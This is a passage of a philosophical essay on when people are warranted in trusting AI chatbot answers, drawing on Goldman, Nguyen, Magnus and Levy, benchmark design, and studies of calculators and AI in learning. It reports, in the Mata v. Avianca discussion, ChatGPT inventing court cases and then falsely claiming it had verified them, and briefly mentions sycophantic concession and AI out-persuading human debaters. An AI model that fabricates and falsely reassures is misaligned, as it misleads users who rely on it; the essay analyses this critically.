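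### Choosing whom to trust

In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen uses the term "indirect autonomy" for the weaker kind of autonomy, which is governing whom one believes. A person who has it gathers her own evidence about which sources deserve trust and uses it to filter what they tell her, whereas a servile person accepts claims to authority at face value.

Indirect autonomy at least lets a person who remembers why she trusted a source withdraw that trust when her reasons fail, a point Nguyen develops from an argument by Philip Nickel. Someone who memorised from a textbook that egg yolks are bad for you has no way of updating the belief when the science changes. The patient could stop trusting the chatbot if she learned that it had given several neighbours bad advice, even though she still could not say what was wrong with the pharmacology.

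In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Elijah Millgram doubts that outsiders can identify a specialised field's experts, because each field has its own standards for a good argument and outsiders can't tell which arguments meet them. Nguyen replies that outsiders can often judge results. He cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning, but he can see that planes generally fly safely. Success in one field can also be a reason to trust another. Nuclear engineering has visible successes and depends on theoretical physics, so a person who trusts the engineers has some reason to trust the physicists. If the fields that use a theory begin to fail, that can be a reason to distrust the theory.

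Inferring reliability in one field from success in another works less well for a chatbot than it does for physics and nuclear engineering. Success in nuclear engineering supports physics because the engineering would fail if the physics were badly wrong. A chatbot's good recipes don't depend in that way on what it has learned about drugs, so a cook's experience with its recipes may not be evidence that she can trust it about her tablets. She needs evidence of how well it answers drug questions, and her own experience may provide very little, since most wrong answers about drug interactions would probably do her no visible harm.

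Even someone who has found the right source faces another problem that worries Millgram. Every practical argument has defeaters, the conditions under which it no longer holds, and outsiders tend not to know them. Nguyen's example is an exercise for stiff shoulders that he learns from a physical therapist and passes on to friends. It helps shoulders stiff from hunching over a laptop, does nothing for those stiff from a car accident, and makes a rare nerve condition worse. The therapist knows all this, but Nguyen doesn't. A chatbot user is in Nguyen's position when she applies a sound general answer to herself.

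As a remedy, Nguyen suggests narrowing what passes between expert and outsider. A laboratory could explain a complicated blood test to every researcher who might use it, or accept samples collected to exact instructions and send back one measurement with a list of what might have gone wrong. The second arrangement hides how the test works but leaves fewer places for an outsider to make a mistake. A typical chatbot, by contrast, accepts a question in almost any form. A chatbot answering questions about drug interactions might be safer if it first required the patient's age, kidney function and full list of medicines than if it offered a longer explanation.

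Hiding the workings reduces the user's direct understanding. Nguyen thinks people must sometimes accept this, since they often need experts precisely because experts think differently from them. Nguyen calls himself "lousy at accounting" and trusts his accountant because the accountant thinks differently. An indicator that marked users down whenever they could not explain an answer would penalise much of the deference that makes expertise useful.

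### Checks that other people make

Zagzebski, Lange and Nguyen all expect the user to do a good deal. In his later work on what he calls epistemically engineered environments, Goldberg (2020) focuses on the people who make a source fit to rely on. A shopper who reads the weight on a grocer's scale seldom tests it, and may never have thought about how anyone does. If inspectors test the scales and remove faulty ones, her belief about the weight can still be warranted, partly because of their work.

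The same could be true of AI answers. Suppose a chatbot would get 100 of 1,000 drug questions wrong, but pharmacists find and correct 80 of those errors before release. A patient who never checks the answers will receive 980 correct ones. Another patient uses the chatbot without the pharmacists' corrections and, with great effort, catches 30 of the 100 errors herself, so she ends up with 930. She has more direct autonomy than the first patient but is less well informed.

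But if the company dismisses the pharmacists without telling anyone, she will keep accepting answers as before, and her behaviour will not show that her dependence is now less well supported. Measuring warrant therefore requires examining the checks around the system as well as the people using it. Good quality control also does not give her control over her trust, since she may not know that it exists or what would show that it had failed.

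### Why correct acceptance is not enough

Users can accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, yet do so for poor reasons. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that one user may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because the interface encouraged her to. Their behaviour alone does not distinguish them. The paper separates three kinds of deference: uninformed, where accepting is the easiest thing to do; informed, where reliable signals support it; and misinformed, where the user attends carefully to misleading signals. Telling people to be more careful may not help when deference is misinformed, because they will study the misleading signals more closely.

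They assume that a system is accurate and add three conditions it must meet. One of these, epistemic humility, requires the system to communicate the limits of its competence in a way that users can act on. They illustrate its absence with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT reaffirmed that they were. Testing only the first answer would not have detected this false reassurance.

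Warnings about a system's limits work only if users understand them, as the early use of AVA-AI illustrates. The system answers policy questions from a curated set of reports, and more than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries have used it. When it had about 50 reports, it declined to answer between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, and users thought it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, refusals fell below 10 per cent, and users began to read them as judgements about the evidence.

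Epistemic access, the next condition, means that users can in practice inspect, question and contest an answer. A citation alone is not enough, since the source may not support the claim. The remaining condition, resistance to epistemic injustice, requires a system to treat users and affected communities as legitimate knowers. Karnatak and colleagues apply it to IatroBench, a 2026 test that presented the same clinical cases either as a patient's question or as a doctor's. Across five models, responses to the doctor's version gave more complete guidance. Automated grading in the test also missed harm, as a language model used as the judge detected none from withheld help in 73 per cent of the responses that a physician had rated harmful.

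They hold that all three conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. This is persuasive for humility and access, at least in high-stakes work. The case for making the third a condition of warrant is weaker. A patient who receives a vague referral because she is not a doctor has been treated unfairly, but she has not formed an unwarranted belief. Unfair treatment does affect warrant when it makes answers less accurate for some people, which testers can check by reporting results separately for each group.

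A tester can also partly close the gap they find in behavioural measures. To check whether a user accepts correct answers because they sound confident, the tester can give her wrong answers in the same tone and see whether she rejects them. Their broader point still holds, because such a test shows how a user responds to particular signals and gives little evidence of whether she could inspect or contest an answer if she needed to. They offer no scoring method and leave the threshold for each condition to depend on the setting.

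### Five properties to measure

Given the track-record argument, an obvious thing to measure is error sensitivity, or how much more often a user accepts correct answers than wrong ones. The same argument shows why this measure is not enough on its own. The patient who overruled half of the correctable errors and a tenth of the disputed correct answers accepts 97 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers and 65 per cent of its wrong ones. She is far more sensitive to error than a patient who accepts everything, but slightly less accurate, because she replaces the answers she rejects with her own.

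She would do better to take the 46 or so answers she rejects to someone else, such as a pharmacist. If the pharmacist gets 45 of them right, her accuracy rises to nearly 97 per cent. This requires the answers to be re-checkable, meaning that someone can test them by a route that would not fail for the same reason. Re-checkability matters for Karnatak and colleagues' condition of access and for Lange's advice to reconsider when sources conflict. Goldberg's point is that the checker need not be the user.

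Some wrong answers are unavoidable. Even a patient who defers perfectly to a source that is 95 per cent reliable will believe 50 false answers in 1,000, through no fault of her own. Recourse means that she can challenge a wrong answer afterwards, have it corrected, or obtain a remedy. It also supports quality control, since the people responsible for a system can hardly fix errors they never hear about.

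The requirement that people control their own trust comes from defenders of deference. Zagzebski defends deference as something a self-governing person chooses, and Nguyen contrasts it with servility. Both accounts require that the person could choose otherwise if her reasons changed. A patient who would keep believing a chatbot after learning of its repeated errors lacks that control, even if the chatbot is accurate today. The evidence of control is whether she adjusts whom she believes, about what and for how long when her grounds for trust change.

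The last property, independence, belongs to a population rather than to any single user. The patient's disagreement with the chatbot was informative only because their errors were unrelated, and a second opinion is useful for the same reason. If her pharmacist, her neighbour and the magazine all get their answers from the same system, each may have good grounds for trusting it, but their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. A mistake that one person might have caught can then reach all of them at once.

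## Testing an AI source as a novice tests an expert

A patient who cannot judge the pharmacology has to judge the source of the answer instead. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) sets out the evidence a layperson can use to do so. He considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other on a subject where she has no opinions she would rely on. He argues, against Hardwig, that she need not choose between them blindly.

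In one of his examples, a driver rests in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. She can reasonably believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded. She then no longer has a reason to believe him, even though she has learned nothing about the cars. The patient can make the same kind of check. If a chatbot tells her that a drug is safe given her medical history, and she knows that it has never had her records, she can discount that part of the answer without knowing any medicine.

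Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who assess the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each can serve as what the philosopher Edward Craig called an indicator property, a feature people use to judge whether an informant will tell the truth. It is useful only while reliable informants have it more often than unreliable ones, so a pharmacist's certificate would be no guide if anyone could print one. An AI system may have every feature that people look for in an expert, so we need to know whether each kind of evidence still separates reliable sources from unreliable ones.

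### Arguments

An expert's argument usually contains some statements that a novice cannot check from her own knowledge, which Goldman calls esoteric, and some that she can, which he calls exoteric. The claim that one drug slows the enzyme that breaks down the other is esoteric for the patient, but the claim that the leaflet in the box names the other drug is exoteric, because she can read the leaflet.

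A novice has direct justification for a conclusion if she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support it. Novices rarely have this in a specialised field. Indirect justification is easier to get, because she only has to infer from how the experts argue which of them knows more. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the novice cannot tell whether any rebuttal is correct. But superior knowledge would explain the pattern, and the expert who knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign of mastery, and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply this way without the knowledge.

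This inference works only if arguing fluently and in detail is hard without expertise, or at least without unusual training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to think that AI has made it easy. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

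The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead over these coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, with replies of about 51 words sent after a minute and a half. In the first experiment, its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI supplies and how fast, which a novice could easily mistake for expertise. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

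The experiment measured changes of opinion about policy, not how often people came to believe something false. Also, a chatbot that answers a question about tablets is not usually instructed to persuade. But the AI argued well for a stance that the researchers had assigned it, so a novice who judged by the quality of the arguments would mostly have learned which side the AI had been assigned.

Another weakness of a chatbot's explanations as indirect evidence is that the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer, because a language model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text. When a human expert explains a conclusion, the novice treats the explanation as a sample of the knowledge behind it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT told the lawyer that it had double-checked the cases in legal databases. Magnus notes in *On trusting chatbots* that it had no way to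 consult them.

Direct justification does not have this problem. If the premises are true and support the conclusion, how the system arrived at them does not matter. A patient who asks which line of the leaflet supports the answer, and then reads it, has evidence that does not depend on how well the chatbot argues. Arguments from an AI source remain useful to the extent that they lead her to statements she can check.

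### Agreement from other sources

People often settle a disagreement between experts by counting how many others agree with each side. Goldman doubts that numbers alone are much evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does. Similarly, repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible.

He supports this with a calculation. Let H be the claim that the tablets are safe together. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after hearing from a source equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For one source, X, that ratio is

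P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H),

where P(X | H) is the probability that X asserts H if H is true, and P(X | not H) is the probability that X asserts it if H is false. If a second source, Y, also asserts H, the ratio becomes

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H).

The probability that both assert H is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X has. The ratio for both sources can therefore be written as

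[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is the evidence the patient already had from X. Y adds only the second bracket, which is how much more likely Y is to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the follower adds nothing. A source that agrees 80 or 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. It has no value as a second opinion, even though it may be as reliable as X.

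Suppose X asserts H with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, and the patient starts with even odds on H.

| Second source, which agrees | Chance of agreeing when X is right | Chance of agreeing when X is wrong | Combined ratio | Probability that H is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9 | 90% |
| Independent, as good as X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | 98.8% |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 90% |
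| Partly dependent | 0.95 | 0.6 | 14.25 | 93.4% |

A patient who asks two chatbots is probably closest to the last row, since the two may share training data. Testers can find out how close by measuring how often the two make the same mistakes. With these figures, she would need about five more chatbots to gain as much as she would from one independent source, even if each added as much as the second did. Each would probably add less, because the errors that several chatbots fail to reveal are likely to be the ones they share.

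A novice learns more from disagreement than from agreement. In the partly dependent case, the second chatbot contradicts the first 5 per cent of the time when the first is right and 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A contradiction therefore divides the odds that the first is right by eight, from 9 to a little over 1, almost as large a change as disagreement from an independent source would cause. Asking a second chatbot is thus a reasonable way to look for errors, although its agreement should add little confidence. It would still miss 60 per cent of the first one's errors, compared with 10 per cent for the independent source.

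The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that a novice may assume two sources are independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from a common third party. The patient has even less reason to make that assumption about chatbots.

A second source is independent of the first only if it reached its answer in a way that could have avoided the first source's mistake. Goldman says it can do this by bypassing the first source altogether, as another eyewitness would, or by examining the first source's reasons and looking for objections before agreeing. A chatbot that retrieves the current leaflet is partly independent of one that answers from its training alone. If two chatbots retrieve the same web page, they lack this independence, and the patient can see that for herself if they show links.

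### Benchmarks as credentials

Most people never test an expert's knowledge themselves and instead rely on someone who has. Goldman treats degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because the people who award them give them to trainees who have mastered the methods and facts they consider basic.

Elizabeth Anderson gave credentials a larger role in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She proposed that laypeople judge scientists on their expertise, their honesty, their "epistemic responsibility" and whether trustworthy experts agree with them. She ranked expertise from laypeople, through people with doctorates in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Responsible experts share their data, submit to peer review and answer objections.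 Someone who merely repeats a refuted claim is arguing irrationally, and a listener can notice this without knowing the subject. Anderson thought anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily apply these criteria. That seems optimistic for consensus, since judging it can require reading surveys and reviews of the scientific literature.

Testing a source by how it answers objections needs some adjustment for chatbots, because a sycophantic system may fail by conceding too readily rather than by repeating itself. A tester can raise a bad objection to a correct answer and a good objection to a wrong answer, and see whether the system concedes only to the good objection.

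The nearest thing an AI system has to a degree is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A person's exam result is good evidence of how they would do on questions that were not on the exam, because people usually learn a subject in order. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, remark that it would be surprising to meet a pianist who could play a sonata but not a simple chord. Chatbots of that period did have such gaps. For example, ChatGPT could solve undergraduate mathematics problems but often failed at simple addition. Current systems are far stronger, and that failure is a poor guide to them. But a high score on hard questions still does not guarantee a high score on easy ones, so testers should include both.

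A test can also mislead if its questions have leaked into the system's training data. Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. DuVall thinks this definition suits people but cannot account for language models. A tester can avoid that dispute by counting correct answers instead of true beliefs, but the questions must still be new. If the system was trained on them, its score may reflect only what it has stored.

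The answer key can also be wrong, which especially distorts comparisons among the best systems. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 50. A system that answers every question correctly scores 950. Another system learned from the same faulty textbook as the people who wrote the key, so it repeats 40 of their 50 mistakes and is otherwise correct. It scores 990, and anyone choosing by score would pick it even though it got only 960 questions right.

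A user can still tell a strong system from a weak one by its benchmark results, much as a customer can tell a pharmacist from an impostor by a licence. The results are better evidence when the tester has no stake in them, keeps the questions private, has the answer key checked by people who did not write it, and draws the questions from the subject the user cares about.

### Interests and biases

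If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other is more credible. Goldman adds that interests can also distort a sincere expert's opinion. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs by funding source. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of the drugs they expected to do well, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a reader who knew only that a drug company had funded a study would have good reason to be cautious about a favourable result.

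A chatbot earns no fee from the patient's tablets, but the company that runs it wants her to come back and may have products to sell. Evidence about financial interests helps her choose between sources only when those interests differ, so it is little help with two chatbots whose developers make money in the same way. It is more useful for particular questions, such as whether she should pay for a subscription from the chatbot's own company.

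Testers can check a chatbot for bias by asking it the same question hundreds of times and changing only the name of the manufacturer. If the answers change with the name, the system has a bias, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody can test a person this way. A court, for example, cannot rerun an expert witness's testimony as though the other side had hired her.

The method detects only biases that someone has thought to look for. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because the other experts a novice might consult for confirmation would have it too. The AI equivalent is a slant in the text that every system learned from. Neither changing the manufacturer's name nor asking another chatbot would reveal it.

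### Track record

Goldman thought that a source's past success might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that she can learn which past answers were right without being an expert, because a statement is esoteric only from a particular position, and positions change. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. If a person's claims of this sort keep turning out to be true, a novice can infer that the person has special knowledge without acquiring any of it herself.

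Repairs work the same way, since anyone can tell whether the air conditioning is running again. A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands. Once a novice has identified a few experts this way, she has some reason to trust the people they train or recommend, which gives her a basis for relying on credentials.

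A user can check a chatbot's advice about a jammed printer in a minute, but much other advice can never be checked. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A similar problem arises when a chatbot advises someone to ignore a mild symptom, because the symptom may well have gone away whatever the advice.

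A user's own experience is also a small sample. Suppose the patient checks 20 answers about medicines and all of them are right. A chatbot that was wrong on 14 per cent of such questions would still have about one chance in 20 of getting them all right. To be equally confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row.

A professional tester can easily ask an AI 300 questions and have pharmacists score the replies. This makes AI easier to check than human experts, since, as Goldman concedes, a juror has no opportunity to find out how often an expert witness has been right. Judging a new version by its developer's record is risky, because a developer may change much more between versions than a medical school changes between one year's graduates and the next, so each version needs its own record. With that precaution, track record is better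 than any of the other four kinds of evidence for telling good AI sources from bad ones, although usually someone other than the user has to collect it.

### What Magnus's five methods can still do

Magnus is more pessimistic. He argues that five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online all work badly with chatbots. His main examples date from 2023, so some of his objections may have depended on the systems of that time.

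One method is to accept a claim because it comes from an authoritative source. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of the world. He considers counter-evidence from Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that their model was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot's representation of any one subject is mixed up with everything else in its training data. That may make errors more likely, but the size of the effect needs to be measured.

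He also says that accurate citation requires looking things up in a library's records, not predicting text. Chatbots with a search function now look things up, which answers part of the objection. The authority then belongs to the page the chatbot found, not to the chatbot.

The next method, judging by style, is still unreliable. A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a field's substance along with its vocabulary. Style is not evidence of knowledge in language models, even better ones, because their remaining mistakes are as well written as their correct answers.

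People also judge whether the content of a claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of those names don't match. Magnus accepts using plausibility to reject answers but not to accept them, because a chatbot does not distinguish between asserting and guessing. The method probably catches fewer errors as systems improve, since absurd errors are the easiest for developers to notice and remove.

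His claim about guessing may be too strong. Cash and Oppenheimer had people and chatbots predict events such as football games and say how confident they were. The chatbots' confidence was at least as accurate a guide as the people's. The chatbots did worse when they judged their own performance at the drawing game Pictionary, and their estimates were less accurate after playing than before, while people's improved. Expressed confidence can therefore be somewhat informative, but users need evidence that it is for the kind of question they are asking.

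Magnus uses "calibration" to mean testing a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This works for an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. But ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis quite well and still be flatly wrong about the thesis. When asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it responded that it had no information, but after a discussion of the related argument it produced several paragraphs, which were often terrible.

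With chatbots, such a failure may not be a coincidence. The user and the system are both likely to know most about subjects that people have written a lot about, so their knowledge may tend to run out in the same places. Stronger systems and web search extend what the system can answer but don't show the user where its knowledge ends, so she should test it on obscure questions as well as familiar ones.

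The last method is sampling, or believing only what several sources confirm. Magnus says that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. He is right that their agreement adds little support for a claim, but disagreement between them can be a useful warning. He also asks why anyone who will also consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One reason is that confirming a claim is often much quicker than finding it. A patient who knows which section of the leaflet to read can check the chatbot's answer faster than she could find the answer from scratch.

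Magnus ends by advising readers not to trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. In 2026 a user can sometimes give such a reason. For example, independent testers may have found a low error rate on this kind of question, or she may have read the cited page herself. The smoothness of the answer is still a poor reason, as it was in 2023.

### Whether the tests themselves take expertise

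Levy objects more generally that a novice who has no idea whom to trust can't use Goldman's criteria to find out, because applying them well takes the expertise she lacks. He agrees that the criteria are the right ones and that people already use them.

Levy goes through the criteria to show this. Paid climate sceptics can argue at least as smoothly as climate scientists. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Looking for bias doesn't settle much either, because each side accuses the other of being motivated by money, and the tobacco industry deliberately funded respectable research into real but rare causes of lung cancer. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make judgements outside their field, and they treat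 those judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who decides between experts is doing something similar, with less knowledge to draw on.

On his account, the criteria only let people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the main universities and journals will trust the scientists they endorse, while someone who trusts other institutions will apply the same criteria and trust different scientists. If people start out trusting the wrong institutions, applying the criteria conscientiously will not correct that.

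Levy's argument is persuasive for the long-running public disputes he has in mind, but many questions people ask chatbots are different. Pharmacists largely agree about common drug interactions, and a team of them can score a chatbot's answers without the patient having to settle a dispute between experts. She only needs to extend the trust she already has in pharmacists to a system they have tested, and Levy allows this use of the criteria. He proposes changing the environment so that the signals people respond to match reliability more closely, for instance by making experts more prominent than charlatans. Publishing error rates from independent tests where users will see them would be one such change.

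The reply works only if both sides accept some check, and in some fields no such check exists. Lackey points out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that people who disagree about subjects such as morality, politics and religion tend also to disagree about who the experts are. A tester who scored a chatbot's moral advice would have to choose the judges, and that choice could largely decide the score. Lackey adds that choosing the wrong expert is especially harmful for a person who follows Zagzebski's preemption thesis, because she then has no grounds left for rejecting even an outrageous claim. If a pastor she regards as a moral authority tells her that women are morally inferior to men, the thesis requires her to set aside everything she knows to the contrary.

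An indicator based on tested accuracy should therefore cover only questions for which people who otherwise disagree would accept the same answer key. That includes most questions about drug interactions, but not whether a lockdown did more good than harm. Levy gives the lockdown question as a case where even experts cannot agree on how to score past predictions.

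## Comparing the case with calculators

Most people who use a calculator trust it without ever having tested it or looked up its error rate, and hardly anyone thinks this is a fault. When cheap calculators reached schools in the 1970s, some teachers and parents feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. People who aren't worried about relying on AI answers often point out that this fear mostly did not come true.

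Whether the comparison holds depends on why it is reasonable to rely on a calculator, and four features seem to matter. A calculator only does arithmetic, and nobody mistakes it for a source on anything else. It almost never makes errors in calculating what the user types. Its procedure is stable, so the same keys give the same result each time. The user can also often check the result roughly in her head. A 15 per cent tip on a $21 bill must be about $3, so if the display shows 31.5, she has misplaced a decimal point.

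None of these features is perfect. Zheng argues in *Impacts of Using Calculators in Learning Mathematics* that calculators sometimes give misleading information and that their notation can confuse students. For example, many cheap calculators give 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 because they carry out operations in the order they are entered, while a scientific calculator gives 14. But each machine always follows the same rule, so a user only has to learn it once.

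### What calculators did to skill

In a 1986 meta-analysis, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 studies of calculators in schools. About half the studies found no significant difference in achievement. Taken together, the studies suggested that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at paper-and-pencil exercises and problem solving, and liked mathematics more. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the average pupil's basic skills. One bad result among a dozen grades could be chance. But fourth-graders are still learning written multiplication and division, so if calculators can displace practice that pupils need, this is a likely age for it.

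Whether pupils had calculators in the test matters because a higher score with one may reflect only the calculator's arithmetic. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, found that computation benefited most clearly when pupils could also use calculators in the test, and that understanding benefited little. Aimee Ellington pooled 53 studies in her 2000 dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, and 54 in a meta-analysis published in 2003. The 2003 meta-analysis found that skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder skills.

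Most of Ellington's studies date from the 1980s and 1990s. More recent research has linked heavier calculator use with weaker mathematics, although students who find arithmetic hard may simply use calculators more. The good results also come from classrooms where teachers still taught arithmetic. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, calculators help provided that pupils also learn mental methods. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* reports that the same evidence review recommends regular but not daily use for primary pupils. So the fear about calculators was largely mistaken, but the evidence against it comes from pupils who kept practising without them.

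### Calculators that gave wrong answers

Those pupils probably kept the skill they needed for a rough check. To find out whether people actually make such a check, researchers have altered calculators to show wrong answers. Glasgow and Reys did this in 1998 to study how far college students defer to a calculator. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three studies that used the same method with American undergraduates, who believed they were helping to test a tutoring program.

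In the first study, 120 students had an on-screen calculator that worked properly, and another 120 had one that added 15 per cent to the answers to two of six problems. In one of those two, students worked out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. In the other, they divided a tuition bill of $6,766 by 12. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if she retyped the whole sum, or saw the wrong answer and entered the right one instead. With the normal calculator, about 2 per cent of students retyped the grandmother problem and none retyped the tuition problem, so suspicion in the other group was almost certainly a response to the errors.

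The second study, with 120 students, raised the added error to 120 per cent, which made the grandmother 114 years old. It also included two answers that broke a basic rule of arithmetic, such as a negative result for −9 × −7. The third study, with 122 students, repeated the second but offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. The table gives the share of calculator users who showed suspicion on each problem.

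| Problem | 15% added | Large error | Large error, prize offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, shown with the wrong sign | – | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | – | 26% | 38% |

(The first two percentages in the last column follow from the paper's counts, 53 of 96 and 28 of 94. The paper itself prints 52 and 38 per cent.)

Students with better number skills were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies, though no less likely to use the calculator. Wording the sum as a story also helped in the second and third studies, but not in the first, where the errors were small. This makes sense, because 114 is an absurd age for someone born in 1942 but an unremarkable number on its own. Across the studies, LaCour and colleagues found that the larger error made little difference unless the problem was also a story.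 A four-second delay before the answer did not help, and neither did the prize, though students offered it scored higher on the other mathematics questions.

The experiments were small, with only a few wrong answers each, and the measure may have missed students who had doubts but did not act on them. Students who had used calculators for years without seeing one fail also had good reason to believe the display.

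Still, the results suggest that relaxed dependence on calculators is safe mainly because their errors are so rare, not because users check them. Suppose a user notices 21 per cent of wrong answers, as students did with the grandmother's age in the first study. Missing the rest hardly matters with a calculator that is wrong once in 100,000 sums, but she will accept about 40 false answers from a source that is wrong 50 times in 1,000.

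### What AI help did to skill

The closest AI counterpart to the classroom research on calculators is a field experiment at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in a journal in 2025). Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students solved practice problems, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and others with no AI, and then they all took an exam with no help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

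The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three groups. One had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports effects that correspond to these average scores out of 100:

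| Group | Practice, with any help | Exam, with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Anyone who judged the tools by practice scores would have thought both helped students learn. Students with GPT Base did not think they had done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

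Bastani and colleagues conclude that students using GPT Base were mostly copying its answers. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Students did worse on practice problems where it made more errors of logic, but not detectably worse on the matching exam problems, so there was no clear sign that it harmed learning by teaching them its mistakes. Errors of arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much as errors of logic, though students should have found them easier to catch. The students' most common request was simply for the answer, which also suggests copying.

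Current systems are much better at school mathematics than GPT-4 was in 2023, so the 51 per cent figure is out of date. The harm to learning may remain, because a student can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on logs from the mathematics platform ALEKS, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. The study is weaker evidence than an experiment because the researchers did not decide who used AI. It also had not been peer reviewed when FutureEd, an education think tank, described it.

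*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite effect. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

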